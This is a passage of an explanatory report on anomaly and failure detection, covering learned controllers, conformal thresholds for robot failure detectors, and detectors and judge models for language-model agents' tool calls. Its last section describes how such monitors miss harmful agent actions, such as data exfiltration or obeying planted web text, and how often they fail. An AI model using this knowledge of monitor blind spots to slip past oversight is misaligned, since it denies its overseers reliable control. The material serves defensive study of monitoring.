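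Aljaafari and colleagues tested DEEDEE on a cart that balances a pole and on two simulated robot arms, Reacher and Pusher. For the cart and Reacher, they added noise that carried over from one step to the next, either to the sensor readings or to the machine's state. With noisy readings, DEEDEE had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.96 and equalled or beat DEXTER in seven of twelve tests. With a noisy state, it beat DEXTER in ten of twelve.

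DEEDEE did much worse on some older tests. For four of the five severe disturbances to Reacher, such as random changes to its commands, it scored between 0.65 and 0.72, while PEDM scored 0.95 or more. PEDM can detect an arm that does not move as commanded because it predicts the next state from the current state and the command, but DEEDEE does not receive the command.

The noise levels also show that behaviour can be abnormal without being unsafe. Aljaafari and colleagues define light noise as reducing the controller's total reward by 1%, and strong noise as halving it. In one test with the cart, DEEDEE's AUROC was 0.90 for light noise and 0.93 for strong noise. A detector that detects a nearly harmless disturbance almost as well as a serious one will raise many alarms that need no response.

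### A clock with a perfect score

DEEDEE's tests start each episode normally and introduce an anomaly partway through. The AUROC then compares moments before the anomaly with moments after it, so any score that rises with time will do well. A "detector" that only counted the steps since the start would have an AUROC of 1, because every abnormal moment comes after every normal one.

Real detectors' scores depend partly on how much of an episode has passed. A lander in free fall is easier to predict than one touching the ground, so prediction errors tend to grow towards the end of an episode even if nothing is wrong. Mittag and colleagues measured this effect on LunarLander by taking fault-free episodes of up to 500 steps and labelling everything from step 166 as abnormal. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories drift apart, had an AUROC of 0.81 on these artificial labels.

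To remove the effect of elapsed time, the tester flies each episode twice from the same random starting point, once with the fault and once without, and compares the two flights at the same step, such as step 300. A detector that only tracks elapsed time gives both flights the same score at that step, so its AUROC falls to 0.5, the level of guessing. Under this comparison, the trajectory detector fell from 0.90 to 0.54. PEDM fell only from 0.94 to 0.87, so most of its performance did not depend on elapsed time.

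After an engine fault, the two flights diverge. By step 300, the healthy lander may be on the ground while the faulty one is still in the air. The comparison therefore includes all the fault's later effects, which is reasonable because a detector in use would have that evidence too.

### Nine faults on a lunar lander

Mittag and colleagues used the matched-time comparison to test eight detectors on nine faults, with 20 faulty episodes for each. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless steps that detector would flag at a threshold that catches 95% of abnormal steps. They measured the delay at a different threshold, which they set in advance from normal data. An episode without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps.

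| Fault | AUROC | False-positive rate per step | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on all readings | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings drop to zero at random | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Some readings shuffled in time | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| All readings shift suddenly | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Readings arrive late | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Engine repeats an old command | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Every movement is exaggerated | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
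| Movements are exaggerated only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |
| Movements become gradually more exaggerated | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |

Corrupted readings are easy to detect unless they are just late, but faults in the machine are much harder to detect. The table overstates performance because it shows only the best detector for each fault, chosen after the results were known, and an owner would not know which fault to expect. The autoencoder was not the best detector for any fault. Over all nine faults, it had an average AUROC of 0.71, a false-positive rate of 67% and a detection delay of 130 steps.

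The five faults in the readings may be unrealistic because the researchers edited the recordings after the flight, so the controller never reacted to the bad readings. A real sensor fault would have changed the controller's commands and therefore the flight path.

PEDM has the highest AUROC for exaggerated movements but takes almost the whole episode to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score among held-out normal transitions, and scores from the faulty flight were usually above those from the healthy flight but below this threshold. A detector that uses simple statistics of recent readings had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.90, but raised an alarm after 27 steps.

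The benchmark counts every step after a fault starts as abnormal, even if the lander still lands safely. Its detection rates therefore measure how well a detector finds faults, which may differ a lot from how well it finds danger.

### Running the model backwards

Prediction errors have a well-known weakness as anomaly scores: some normal transitions are simply hard to predict, such as a leg bouncing on the ground. Later in 2026, the same three researchers tested a possible solution. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model to predict the next state and another to work backwards from the next state to the current one. A bounce should be difficult for both, so subtracting one result from the other might cancel the difficulty and leave only what is truly abnormal:

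contrast = log q(next state | current state, command) − log r(current state | next state, command)

Here q and r are the probability densities that the forward and backward models assign to what happened. At each time step, the detector, ACTI, measures how many standard deviations the contrast is from its normal average for that step, then averages this over the last 20 steps.

The researchers compared ACTI with 14 other detectors on six simulated tasks. They trained ten controllers for each task and refitted the detectors to each one. ACTI had the highest matched-time AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. At a 95% detection rate, ACTI flagged 12.8% of harmless steps, while PEDM flagged 22%.

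Removing the backward model, while keeping the rest of the processing the same, made no significant difference to AUROC or false-positive rate. The forward-only version also raised alarms about two steps sooner and did significantly better on a measure that combines precision and detection rate. The researchers recommend this version. They suggest that comparing each step with its own normal average had already removed much of the shared difficulty. The two models also learned from the same transitions, so their errors may be correlated.

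Most of ACTI's advantage came from more conventional choices. For faults of moderate severity, averaging over 20 steps raised the AUROC by 0.04 but delayed alarms by four steps. Using a separate baseline for each time step added 0.009 to the AUROC and raised alarms 16 steps earlier. Separate baselines suit tasks that always start in a similar way, but a delivery robot on continuous duty has no natural starting point from which to count steps.

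Including the command in the models raised the AUROC by only 0.010, but alarms also came six steps earlier. A pilot study that used one controller and a before-and-after comparison had estimated the AUROC gain at 0.09. The true gain is small, probably because these controllers nearly always issue the same command in the same state, so the command adds little information when the model already has the state. Including commands might help more for a controller whose commands vary more in the same state.

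The overall scores cover only the four kinds of fault that the researchers could vary in a controlled way in all six tasks. Three are easily detected corruptions of the readings, and the fourth is a stuck actuator. When readings arrived late on LunarLander, ACTI's AUROC was only about 0.68, and an autoencoder's was 0.507.

The reported delays also depend on very loose thresholds, which the researchers set so that about 5% of harmless steps would raise an alarm. ACTI raised its first alarm an average of 11 steps after a fault began, and PEDM after 12.5. A detector that flagged 5% of steps at random would take about 20 steps on average, so some of the quick detections may be luck. In the earlier benchmark, PEDM had a much stricter threshold and an average delay of 272 steps. The faults and tasks were different too, but the threshold probably explains much of the gap.

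At ten commands a second, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean one harmless command flagged every two seconds. The researchers set each threshold from 20 normal episodes of at most 1,000 steps, which is far too little data to find a threshold that allows only one false alarm a day.

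## How is the threshold set, and what does a promised false-alarm rate guarantee?

Owners of learned controllers often have to set a threshold from only ten or twenty normal runs. Conformal prediction can set one from a sample this small, with a stated limit on the false-positive rate. FIDeL and the five robot detectors in this section all use it. The limit is mathematically sound, but it guarantees less than an owner might assume.

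### From successful rollouts to a threshold

The method has four steps:

1. Run the controller until it has completed N successful rollouts that the detector has not been trained on.
2. For each rollout, record the highest anomaly score it reached at any time.
3. Choose a target false-positive rate α, sort the N maxima from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
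4. Raise an alarm whenever a new score exceeds that value.

Huang, Cai and colleagues used this method for a surgical robot that learned from human demonstrations (*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, 2026). They collected 19 successful rollouts for each task and set α at 5%. Since (19 + 1) × 0.95 = 19, the threshold is the 19th smallest of the 19 maxima, which is the largest.

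Suppose the sorted maxima are 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.3, 3.4, 3.6, 3.7, 3.9, 4.0, 4.2, 4.5, 4.7, 5.0, 5.3, 5.8 and 6.4 (invented figures). The threshold is 6.4. With a target of 10%, it would be the 18th value, 5.8.

The 5% comes from considering one new successful rollout together with the 19 old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new rollout from the old ones, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest maximum. The new rollout raises a false alarm only if its maximum is the highest, which has a 1 in 20 chance.

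This argument holds whatever the shape of the distribution. It also holds when high scores come in bursts, because each rollout contributes only one maximum, however strongly its successive scores depend on each other.

The argument works only if the old and new rollouts are exchangeable, meaning every order of the 20 is equally likely. Exchangeability fails if the lighting changes, someone retrains the controller, or the robot gets a new gripper.

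With N successful rollouts, the lowest false-alarm rate the method can guarantee is 1 / (N + 1), so a target of 1% requires at least 99 rollouts and a target of 0.1% requires at least 999.

### What the 5% covers

The 5% is a rate per rollout. If each rollout takes 30 seconds, a robot that works without a break completes 120 an hour, and a 5% rate allows false alarms to interrupt six of them. To promise no more than one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the owner would need a target of 1 in 120,000, which requires 119,999 successful rollouts, or about 1,000 hours of recording. In general, promising an average of one false alarm in a given period requires calibration data from about that much successful operation.

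The promised rate is also an average over situations. Suppose a robot does 90% of its rollouts by day and 10% at night, and its detector raises no false alarms by day but raises one in half of the night rollouts. The average false-alarm rate is 5%, which meets a promised rate of 5%, but the operators working at night would probably switch the detector off.

The 5% false-positive rate is an average over all the thresholds the team might have set. The true rate for any one threshold also depends on which 19 rollouts were used for calibration. If they happened to be unusually smooth, the threshold is too low. The true rate exceeds f only if all 19 maxima fall below the level that a share f of rollouts would exceed, which has probability (1 − f)^19. About one threshold in seven set this way therefore has a true rate above 10%, and one in twenty has a true rate above 14.6%.

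Each false-alarm guarantee applies to only one detector. The surgical robot has a fixed camera and a wrist camera, each with its own threshold. If an alarm from either camera stops the robot, the guaranteed limit on false alarms rises from 5% to 10%.

Finally, the promised false-alarm rate covers only successful rollouts, so it doesn't guarantee how many failures the detector will catch. A detector that gave each rollout a single random score would still meet a promised rate of 5%, but it would catch only 5% of failures. Huang and colleagues got a similar result in the surgical tests with an alternative anomaly score, which measures how uncertain their model is about the next image. With the wrist camera, this score raised no false alarms in 80 successful rollouts and caught 4.1% of failures.

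### How much a small test can confirm

Huang and colleagues tested their main detector on 20 new successful rollouts for each of four tasks. With the wrist camera, it raised no false alarms on three of the tasks. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing none in 20 independent rollouts is (1 − f)^20, which drops to 5% when f is 13.9%. Seeing no false alarms in 20 rollouts therefore rules out only rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence.

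In the fourth task, where the robot places a ring over a post, two of the 20 successful rollouts raised a false alarm. The true false-alarm rate for this task could be from about 1% to 32%. Over all 80 rollouts, the rate was 2.5%, with a 95% range of roughly 1% to 9%. This result is consistent with the 5% target but cannot confirm it.

The team also retrained the detector from different random starting points. The four versions, including the main one, averaged a false-positive rate of 4.7% and a detection rate of 93.4%, compared with 2.5% and 95.6% for the main version. The averages better indicate what another hospital would get from repeating the work.

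### What the detectors measure

Conformal prediction works with any anomaly score, so detectors that use it can differ completely in what they measure.

The surgical detector is a form of residual test on images. It uses flow matching, in which a neural network learns to turn random noise gradually into something that resembles its training data. Here the network learns to produce a compressed description of the camera image four steps ahead, given the last four images and the commands in between. It trains only on successful demonstrations.

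The detector runs this process backwards to work out which noise would have produced the image that arrived. The noise values are ordinary for an ordinary image but extreme for one that does not follow from the commands. The anomaly score is the sum of the squared noise values. The real description has 2,048 numbers, but if it had only two, noise of 0.5 and −1.0 would score 1.25, and noise of 3 and −4 would score 25.

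When the team instead used the same network to predict one image and took the prediction error as the score, detection with the wrist camera fell from 95.6% to 19.7% and false positives rose to 7.5%. They suggest that this simpler score penalises harmless variation, since tissue can move in several normal ways after the same command. Leaving the commands out of the main detector reduced detection by 12 percentage points.

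*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, which combines two scores. One, the observation score, is based on the difference between the outputs of two neural networks. The first network has fixed random parameters, and the second is trained to match its output on images from successful rollouts. The second matches well on images similar to those and poorly on unfamiliar ones, so a larger difference indicates a less familiar image.

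The other score measures how undecided the controller is. The controllers in these tests produce commands partly at random, so FIPER asks for between 30 and 256 possible movements from the same image. It divides the space around the robot into cells, counts the share p of movements that end in each cell, and calculates the entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Suppose the robot can pass an obstacle on either side. If four of eight sampled movements go left and four go right, the entropy is 1 bit, even though the two groups are far apart. If all eight end in different cells, the entropy is 3 bits. A measure of spread, such as the variance, could not distinguish a robot with two good options from one with no plan.

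FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent decisions and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds. An unfamiliar image alone does not trigger an alarm if the controller's uncertainty about its next action stays low.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, measure indecision by comparing two copies of the controller. They fine-tune both copies on the same data in a different random order. Each copy uses flow matching to turn noise into a movement in ten small steps, and at each step it computes a direction of travel. The anomaly score is based on the average of:

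s / (1 − s) × (difference between the two directions)²

Here s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished movement. A difference of 0.2 adds 0.04 at s = 0.5, where the weight is 1, and 0.36 at s = 0.9, where the weight is 9. The two copies start from the same pre-trained network, so they may fail on the same inputs.

The other two detectors read the controller's internal activity. *SAFE* (2025) monitors vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. The researchers noticed that the numbers in such a network's last layer often fall in a different region when the robot is failing, whatever the task. They train a small network to recognise this difference. It adds less than a millisecond to each decision, but training it requires both failed and successful rollouts.

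SAFE's training treats every moment of a failed rollout as a failure. If a robot drops a pot 20 seconds into a 30-second task, training also raises the scores for the 20 normal seconds before the drop. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) argue that these wrong labels blur the boundary between normal and failing behaviour. Labelling every moment by hand is expensive, so they first train the detector on rough labels computed automatically from how much consecutive plans disagree and how large the planned movements are.

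People then label only the rollouts that the detector classifies with the least certainty. Ma and colleagues report that this improves failure detection and alarm timing for three vision-language-action models. The human labels help because a robot can fail by freezing or by flailing, and a weighted sum cannot score very small and very large movements as equally suspicious.

### Results in one table

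The rates below are all per rollout. A successful rollout counts as a false positive if it raises an alarm at any time.

| Detector | Test tasks | Detection rate per failed rollout | False-positive rate per successful rollout | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical detector, wrist camera | Picking up a needle and placing a ring (simulated); pulling back tissue and inserting a tube (real robot, artificial tissue) | 95.6% | 2.5% | 0.98 seconds after the failure began |
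| FIPER, most sensitive threshold | Sorting, stacking and pushing blocks (simulated); folding a rope and pushing a chair (real) | 91% | 35% | 30% of the way through the time allowed |
| Two-copy comparison | Pushing a block and household tasks (simulated); handling bowls and a toy brick (real) | About 63% | 19% | About 40% of the way through the time allowed |

The 63% and 40% in the last row are derived from two published averages rather than published directly. One is a balanced accuracy of 72%, which is the mean of the detection rate and the share of successful rollouts without an alarm. The other is a similar measure that gives more credit to early alarms.

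The rows cannot be used to rank the detectors, because the tasks and failures differ. Huang and colleagues caused 230 of their 320 failures deliberately, for example by covering the image with simulated blood or making the gripper open. Their detector caught 98.7% of these but only 87.8% of the 90 that the controller produced by itself, and the lower figure is a better guide to ordinary use.

The choice of camera mattered even more. With the fixed camera, the surgical detector caught only 46.2% of failures, with no false positives. It caught none of the 20 insecure needle grasps, presumably because the camera was too far away to show them, whereas it caught 18 with the wrist camera. An owner who moved the camera would have to measure the detection rate again.

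The researchers also asked a vision-language model directly whether the robot was failing. With the wrist camera, the model flagged 17.8% of failures and 16.2% of successes, which is about as good as guessing.

SAFE's main result is an AUROC of 0.78 on simulated tasks it was not trained on, compared with 0.74 for the best other method. On a real robot arm with 13 varied tasks, no method exceeded 0.64 on new tasks. In one simulated benchmark, failed rollouts always ran until time expired. To keep elapsed time from inflating the results, the researchers compared all rollouts of a task over the same length of time.

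All these tests also used controllers that fail often. The surgical controller succeeded in half of its ordinary attempts to pick up a needle. If half of all rollouts fail, a detector with a detection rate of 95.6% and a false-positive rate of 2.5% gives alarms that are true 97% of the time. If a better controller failed once in 1,000 rollouts, only 3.7% of alarms would be true with the same two rates.

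### Early alarms and reliable alarms

An alarm is most useful before the damage is done, when the evidence is weakest. Römer, Kobras and colleagues measured this trade-off by comparing two versions of FIPER's rule. The usual version raises an alarm only when the observation score and the action score are both high, while the alternative raises one when either score is high.

They also compared several kinds of threshold. A single conformal threshold is calculated from each rollout's maximum score, as in the surgical case. A step-by-step threshold is set separately for each moment, based on what would be a high score at that moment. It is more sensitive early in a rollout, when normal scores are low, but conformal prediction does not bound its false-positive rate.

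| Rule | Threshold | Detection rate per failed rollout | False-positive rate per successful rollout | Average time of alarm (share of time allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | Single conformal | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both scores high | Step-by-step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score high | Single conformal | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score high | Step-by-step | 100% | 95% | 2% |

With a one-minute time limit and the single threshold, switching from "both" to "either" would bring the average alarm forward from 27 seconds to 12, but it would interrupt 57% of successful rollouts instead of 13%. Römer, Kobras and colleagues suggest the "either" rule for cases where a failure could hurt someone or break expensive equipment. That may be right if the response to an alarm is minor, such as slowing down, but a robot that stopped for good at each alarm would finish fewer than half of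 the tasks it could have completed.

The step-by-step threshold has high false-positive rates partly because it is applied many times per rollout. In the sorting task, the controller makes about 12 decisions per rollout. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 46% of successful rollouts would contain at least one. A third option, the conformal band, also varies with time, but its width is set using whole rollouts, so it keeps the guarantee. With the "both" rule, the band caught 72% of failures with 16% false positives, and its alarms came 47% of the way through the rollout.

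It is hard to judge how early an alarm is without knowing when the failure began. FIPER measures alarm times from the start of the rollout, so if the detector raises an alarm in the first second and the robot drops a block for an unrelated reason a minute later, the alarm scores as an excellent early prediction. Ma and colleagues therefore marked the start of each failure by hand, frame by frame. Huang and colleagues also marked the start of each failure, and did not count earlier alarms as detections.

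The alarm delay in the surgical tests averaged 0.98 seconds but varied widely. It was 0.07 seconds when simulated blood covered the camera, 0.44 seconds when the robot dropped a needle, and 3.44 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar position. A one-second delay may be acceptable for a dropped needle, but it is far too long for the millisecond jumps in the earlier surgical-robot attacks.

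Part of the delay comes from the length of the window the detector examines. Among failures that every version caught, using eight past images instead of one increased the average delay from 0.63 to 0.84 seconds. But replacing FIPER's window with a single moment let isolated spikes set off many more false alarms, and the alarms came only slightly earlier.

Computing the score also takes time. On the real robot, the two-copy comparison added 89 milliseconds to each decision, making the controller about one and a half times slower. Its balanced accuracy was 73%. Using four copies raised the accuracy to 78% but added 251 milliseconds. The fastest version, which slightly disturbs the parameters of one controller instead of training another, added 29 milliseconds and had a balanced accuracy of 68%.

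### When conditions change after calibration

Suppose new workshop lamps raise every anomaly score by 2 for the robot in the invented example with 19 calibration maxima. The threshold is still 6.4, so any rollout that would have peaked above 4.4 now raises an alarm. Six of the 19 calibration rollouts peaked above 4.4, so the false-positive rate rises from about 5% to about 32%, although the robot works as well as before. If the lamps lowered the scores instead, the owner would see fewer false alarms and might not notice that the detector was missing more failures.

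*SAFE* tests for this problem directly by calibrating the threshold on familiar tasks and then giving the controller new ones. SAFE's false-positive rate exceeded the target on three of five benchmarks, and none of the other methods tested stayed within the target on all five. The paper still uses conformal prediction as a systematic way to choose a threshold, which is reasonable, but the target rate is not guaranteed on new tasks.

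FIPER's false-positive rate, averaged over targets from 1% to 10%, was also above target, at 13% with the single conformal threshold and 16% with the band. This does not contradict the theorem, because most of the successful test rollouts took place under altered conditions. In the sorting task, for example, about 170 of 260 successes involved blocks of a different size or boxes in a different place.

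Two other departures from the theorem may have contributed. The team used the same rollouts to train the observation score and to set its threshold, which tends to make the calibration scores too low. They acknowledge that the proof needs separate data but say that reusing the rollouts worked well in practice. They also had only ten calibration rollouts for each real-world task, too few to support a target false-alarm rate below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

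Calibration has to use the controller's own runs rather than those of the people who taught it. Huang and colleagues found that typical peak scores were 2% to 8% lower, and varied less, when their controller performed a task than when a human expert did. A threshold based on the expert's runs would probably have been too high and missed some failures.

An owner who knows that conditions have changed can collect another 19 successful rollouts and set a new threshold, but it is harder to notice a change that nobody announced.

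### Testing the promise during operation

One way to detect that the false-positive rate has risen above its target is to keep a running measure of the evidence for it. Statisticians build such measures from martingales, quantities whose expected next value equals their present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

Suppose the target is 5% and the owner wants to know if the rate has risen to something like 20%. She starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After each successful rollout, she multiplies the stake by 4 if there was a false alarm, because 20% is four times 5%. If there was none, she multiplies it by 0.842, which is 80% divided by 95%. At a true rate of 5%, the game is fair:

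0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1

If the true rate is below 5%, the stake tends to shrink. As long as the chance of a false alarm never exceeds 5% in any rollout, Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds however long the robot runs and however often the owner checks. An ordinary statistical test no longer has its stated error rate if someone repeats it every hour until it gives a positive result.

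Three false alarms in six successful rollouts would raise the stake to 4³ × 0.842³, or about 38, and the owner should then stop trusting the threshold. One false alarm in 20 rollouts would leave the stake at about 0.15. If the true false-alarm rate had been 20% from the start, the stake would reach 20 after about 21 successful rollouts, or roughly ten minutes of continuous work at 30 seconds per rollout.

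The cumulative-sum test for residuals keeps returning to zero, so it will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. The martingale avoids this by letting the stake shrink without limit, which makes it slow to detect a late change. After 1,000 successful rollouts at a true rate of 5%, the stake would typically be so small that detecting a rise to 20% would take nearly 700 more rollouts. The owner can reset the stake to 1 every day, but then the 1-in-20 limit applies to each day separately.

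The same calculation can run on the anomaly scores, and it then reacts to a shift before many false alarms have occurred. Both versions show when the old calibration no longer fits, but neither provides a new threshold.

The version that counts false alarms also requires someone to decide which alarms were false. This is easy when the detector only records alarms without stopping the robot, because the owner can see whether the task succeeded. When an alarm stops the robot, the owner can't see whether the rollout would have succeeded, and so has to let some rollouts continue after an alarm or have a person judge each alarm.

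## Does the method work on software agents that issue computer commands?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. To fix a bug, for example, it might search the files, edit one, run the tests and upload the result. Each step is a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool, such as a shell or an email service, and arguments that specify what it should do. A log of tool calls is much like the audit records in Denning's model, so anomaly detection is a natural method to try on it.

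### Spotting an impostor from Unix commands

The closest precedent is an experiment with human users. In *Computer Intrusion* (2001), Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues recorded 15,000 commands from each of about 70 users of the Unix operating system. They built a baseline for each of 50 users from that user's first 5,000 commands and divided the rest into blocks of 100. They then inserted blocks from the other 20 users to simulate masqueraders. The researchers who ran the detectors did not know where the inserted blocks were.

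One of the six methods, called uniqueness, gives a high score to commands that the user has never typed before, especially if few other people type them. Another looks at which command follows which. In simplified form, each command adds this amount to the block's score:

log( probability of the command among all users / probability that this user types it after the previous command )

A step with a probability of 2% among all users but 0.1% for this user adds log 20, or 3.0. A step with a probability of 3% among all users but 30% for this user subtracts 2.3.

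The methods can give opposite results. One masquerader kept repeating the commands *sed*, *ln* and *sh*. The account's owner had used all three, so the uniqueness score fell. But he had never typed *ln* after *sed* or *sh* after *ln*, so the scores based on order rose sharply.

| Method | What it looks for | Detection rate per block | False-positive rate per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | New and rare commands | 39.4% | 1.4% |
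| Bayes one-step Markov | Unusual pairs of commands | 69.3% | 6.7% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | Unusual longer patterns | 49.3% | 3.2% |
| Compression | Commands that compress badly alongside the user's old ones | 34.2% | 5.0% |
| Sequence-Match | Runs of ten commands unlike any in the baseline | 36.8% | 3.7% |
| IPAM | Commands that are hard to predict from the previous one | 41.1% | 2.7% |

None of the first four methods met the researchers' target false-positive rate of 1%. In 15,000 commands, which took some users a few days to issue and others a few months, the uniqueness method would raise about two false alarms and the one-step method about ten. Only about a third of the one-step method's alarms were true, even though masqueraders made up 4.7% of the data, far more than on a real system.

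Updating the baselines helped two methods and harmed two others. The compression method updated a user's baseline only after a stretch without alarms, which lowered the typical scores in the baseline and therefore the threshold. Eventually the method began to flag the user's ordinary variation as an attack.

This test was hard because the masqueraders were ordinary users doing ordinary work. The researchers also left out the commands' arguments to protect privacy, so a detector could not tell deleting one temporary file from deleting a whole project. An agent's log normally includes the arguments, which should make detection easier.

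### What a baseline for an agent contains

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. In a month of normal records, the agent looks up the order, checks the refund policy, pays the customer and sends an email. A baseline of this sequence would reveal a payment made before the policy check. A baseline of arguments would reveal a $4,000 refund when most are below $200. The shop could also record data flows, meaning which tools receive each tool's output, and notice a customer's card number being sent to a web search. If it recorded permissions, it would notice the agent opening the payroll folder for the first time.

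A refund agent repeats similar tasks, but a general-purpose agent may repair a database in the morning and book flights in the afternoon. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for systems of several agents. A departure is easy to spot when the agents take turns in a fixed order, but when one agent assigns work to the others as work proceeds, the order varies between runs, so there is no single normal sequence to compare against.

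A person's habits also change gradually, whereas replacing an agent's model, like retraining any learned controller, can suddenly make the baseline wrong for every copy. A thousand copies produce as many records in an hour as one copy would in six weeks, so the owner can rebuild the baseline quickly, but they also produce a thousand times as many false alarms.

An agent may also misunderstand its instructions or obey text that an attacker has planted in a web page. In either case it is more like a legitimate user misusing his access than a masquerader, so its harmful commands may not stand out.

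### Two baselines learned from tool calls

In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built a detector that learns from records of normal tool calls. One of their test agents directs patients at a clinic. The agent extracts keywords from a description of symptoms, analyses them, and fetches a checklist from each relevant department. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, it may query orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order.

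TraceAegis infers from the records that the order of the departments does not matter. It splits each record into short units, such as "extract keywords, analyse symptoms, query orthopaedics". A language model then summarises the conditions that go with each unit, such as knee or arm pain. A new record raises an alarm if it contains a unit that is not in the baseline, or a familiar unit under the wrong conditions, for example if foot pain leads to the ear, nose and throat department.

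The table compares TraceAegis, which used the language model DeepSeek-V3, with the same model judging the records directly. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision and detection rates, which imply a test on 300 harmless and 300 abnormal records for each agent.

| Agent | Detector | Detection rate per record | False-positive rate per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | TraceAegis | 96% | 3.3% |
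| Clinic | Model alone | 78% | 5% |
| Company purchasing | TraceAegis | 93% | 7% |
| Company purchasing | Model alone | 76% | 4% |

The baseline clearly helped at the clinic. In purchasing, it caught more anomalies but raised more false alarms. TraceAegis's false-positive rate depended heavily on the language model, varying between 1% and 36% across the five models tested.

Both agents follow a set workflow, which favours a learned baseline. TraceAegis also keeps every relationship it has found, even as new data arrives. After a model update, it would still accept the old version's routes as well as the new ones, so the baseline would become more permissive over time.

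*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tried a less structured approach. It trained an autoencoder on 5,752 normal trajectories (complete sequences of an agent's steps) to reconstruct sensible sequences and match each one with its task. The autoencoder can therefore raise an alarm either because the steps make little sense together or because they make sense for a different task.

On synthetic anomalies, Trajectory Guard had a detection rate of 91% and a precision of 94%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 5% per trajectory. An isolation forest, the kind of detector that DEEDEE uses, did worse than guessing, catching 70% of the anomalies but flagging more than three quarters of the harmless trajectories. Advani's explanation is that the isolation forest received the average of all the steps in a trajectory, which one bad step barely changes.

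Trajectory Guard did less well on long trajectories, which is a serious weakness for agents that work for hours. Its F1 score fell from 0.96 on trajectories with two to five steps to 0.87 on those with more than ten, and Advani found that it raised more false alarms on long but valid sequences.

Many of the synthetic anomalies were also harmless. A language model made them by inserting wrong steps into good trajectories. In one example, the agent closes a music app halfway through finding songs. Trajectory Guard caught 86% of 3,802 trajectories from a separate security benchmark, but that set contained no normal trajectories, so it can't be used to measure a false-positive rate.

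Suppose a company's agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day and one task goes wrong. At the clinic agent's rates, TraceAegis would raise about 33 false alarms a day, and fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct. This estimate relies on test data. Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a working agent at a technology company, where it caught 132 of 140 planted anomalies, but they report no false-alarm rate for that trial. No developer appears to have published a false-alarm rate for a learned baseline in everyday use.

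### Monitors that judge actions instead

Several other systems described as anomaly detectors are classifiers and do not learn what is normal for a particular agent. *TrajAD* (2026) trains a language model on both normal and damaged trajectories, and *OpenClawBench* (2026) trains one on trajectories with labelled faults. Such classifiers depend on how well their training examples represent real failures. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a classifier that was trained on 35,000 synthetic records and flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

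SentinelAgent belongs to a different group, in which a language model judges behaviour against written policies. He et al. demonstrated it in two case studies. The monitors that developers have widely deployed also work this way.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system for checking the actions of Claude Code, an agent that writes software. File reads and edits within the project go ahead without a check. For most other actions, including shell commands, a second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and decides whether to block the action. It applies more than twenty rules, covering risks such as destroying data or sending it outside the company, and considers whether the user authorised the action. It can therefore allow a rare command because the user asked for it, which an anomaly score cannot do.

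The judge works in two stages. A quick check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first has blocked:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The miss rate is based on only 52 real dangerous actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the judge had identified the danger but concluded too readily that the user had agreed to it.

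### False alarms per working session

A false-positive rate of 0.4% per tool call has very different effects on short and long sessions:

| Checked calls in a session | Average false alarms | Sessions with at least one, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 500 | 2 | 87% |

One customer's data provides a rough check on the false-alarm rate. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the customer's software team had a blocked action in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026. That figure counts correct blocks too, so false alarms affected at most about 10% of sessions. Either a typical session had no more than about 25 checked calls, the false alarms came in bursts, or this team's false-alarm rate was below 0.4%.

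Error rates also depend heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside experiment with deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which auto mode blocked 19.8% of harmless actions and missed 81% of those that exceeded the agent's authority. More than half of the 253 actions exceeded that authority, so the results are a poor guide to ordinary work. But they suggest that error rates of 0.4% and 17% are too low where instructions are vague.

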